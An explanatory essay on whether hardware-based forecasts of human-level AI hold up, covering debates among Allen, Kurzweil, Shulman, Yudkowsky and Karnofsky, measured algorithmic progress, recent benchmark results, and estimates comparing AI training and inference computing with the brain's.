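Artificial intelligence doesn't require scanning a brain, so the main objection to predicting its arrival from hardware is about software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster computers would not produce human-level intelligence without much better software, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think.

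Allen and Greaves saw no sign that understanding of the mind was growing exponentially. They expected a "complexity brake", in which each discovery about the mind exposes more details to explain, making further progress harder. Programs of the time were also brittle, and a system that played chess superbly could do nothing else. Allen and Greaves concluded that people would probably still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

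Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that software had improved quickly. On one standard planning problem, programs in 2003 were about 43 million times as fast as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for 43,000. Over those 15 years, algorithms doubled the speed about 15 times and hardware about ten times. But the example is a well-defined mathematical problem with an obvious measure of success, and Allen and Greaves were asking about software that nobody knew how to specify.

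His other main argument was that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complex, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that about half of them concern the brain. This is a reasonable limit on the amount of inherited design, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to discover. The estimate also leaves out everything a brain learns after birth.

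Machine learning later weakened Allen and Greaves's central premise. Engineers built systems with broad abilities by training them on large amounts of text and other data, without first developing a complete theory of thought. Allen and Greaves were still right that hardware alone was not enough, because the training methods had to be invented too.

In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg agreed that difficult software makes human-level AI less likely in the near term, but argued that the delay would make AI change the world more abruptly. Hardware would keep improving while the software was unfinished. Once somebody wrote the program, existing computers could run many copies of it or run it very fast, and those copies could work on better AI. This argument is weaker if creating the software uses most of the available computing, as training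 the largest models does, although a trained model can still run in many copies.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the biological number itself. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticizes forecasts from Moravec's onwards, especially a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, using quantities such as the amount of computing a brain does while growing up, or the amount evolution used to produce the brain. Her median date for such a system was around 2050.

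Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. An AI's requirement also falls as its designers learn better methods, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed when predicting the date at which growing computing power will meet it. Yudkowsky doubts that adjusting for better algorithms can solve this problem, because nobody can predict which discoveries will come or how much computing they will save.

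Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that he used the biological estimates to set rough bounds on the date and did not expect them to identify a particular year. If a training run as large as a very high biological estimate would probably succeed, the date when such a run becomes affordable is a rough latest date. This use is more defensible, though it still assumes that somebody will have a suitable training method by then.

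Later measurements support part of each position. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, that would reduce the requirement about 30,000-fold, so Yudkowsky is right that a fixed requirement can be badly misleading. But they also found that growth in computing had improved the models more than better algorithms had, so a forecaster who ignored computing would have missed the larger cause.

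### What trained AI systems show

AI systems now provide a direct test of whether computing can produce expert abilities without copying a brain. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version that September. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money.

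The same systems still fail at some expert work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Training these systems took far more computing than a human brain does in the time it takes to grow up. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of a brain's activity comes to

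10^15 × 30 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4. The ratio is

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^24 = 500 lifetimes.

Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the ratio falls from 50,000 to 5. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how inefficiently machines learn.

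The comparison supports the view that computing mattered. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of the fastest machine in 2008, would have needed about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. Better algorithms would have reduced that time, but researchers found many of them by running experiments on fast hardware. McCarthy could in principle be right that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, since nobody can rule out an undiscovered program, but the methods that have worked needed machines that did not exist until recently.

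The evidence does not show that matching the brain's operations per second was the threshold for broad expert abilities in AI. Supercomputers reached Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed well over a decade before AI systems had those abilities. By the time AI systems had them, companies were training them on machines more than 100,000 times as fast as that estimate.

Running a trained model, on the other hand, can take less computing than the brain is supposed to need. Schons puts the leading models of late 2025 at about 10^12 parameters. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it produces. At 50 tokens a second, that comes to

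2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 operations per second,

a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number further. The speed that Moravec and Kurzweil tried to forecast was therefore far too low for training these systems and higher than necessary for running one.
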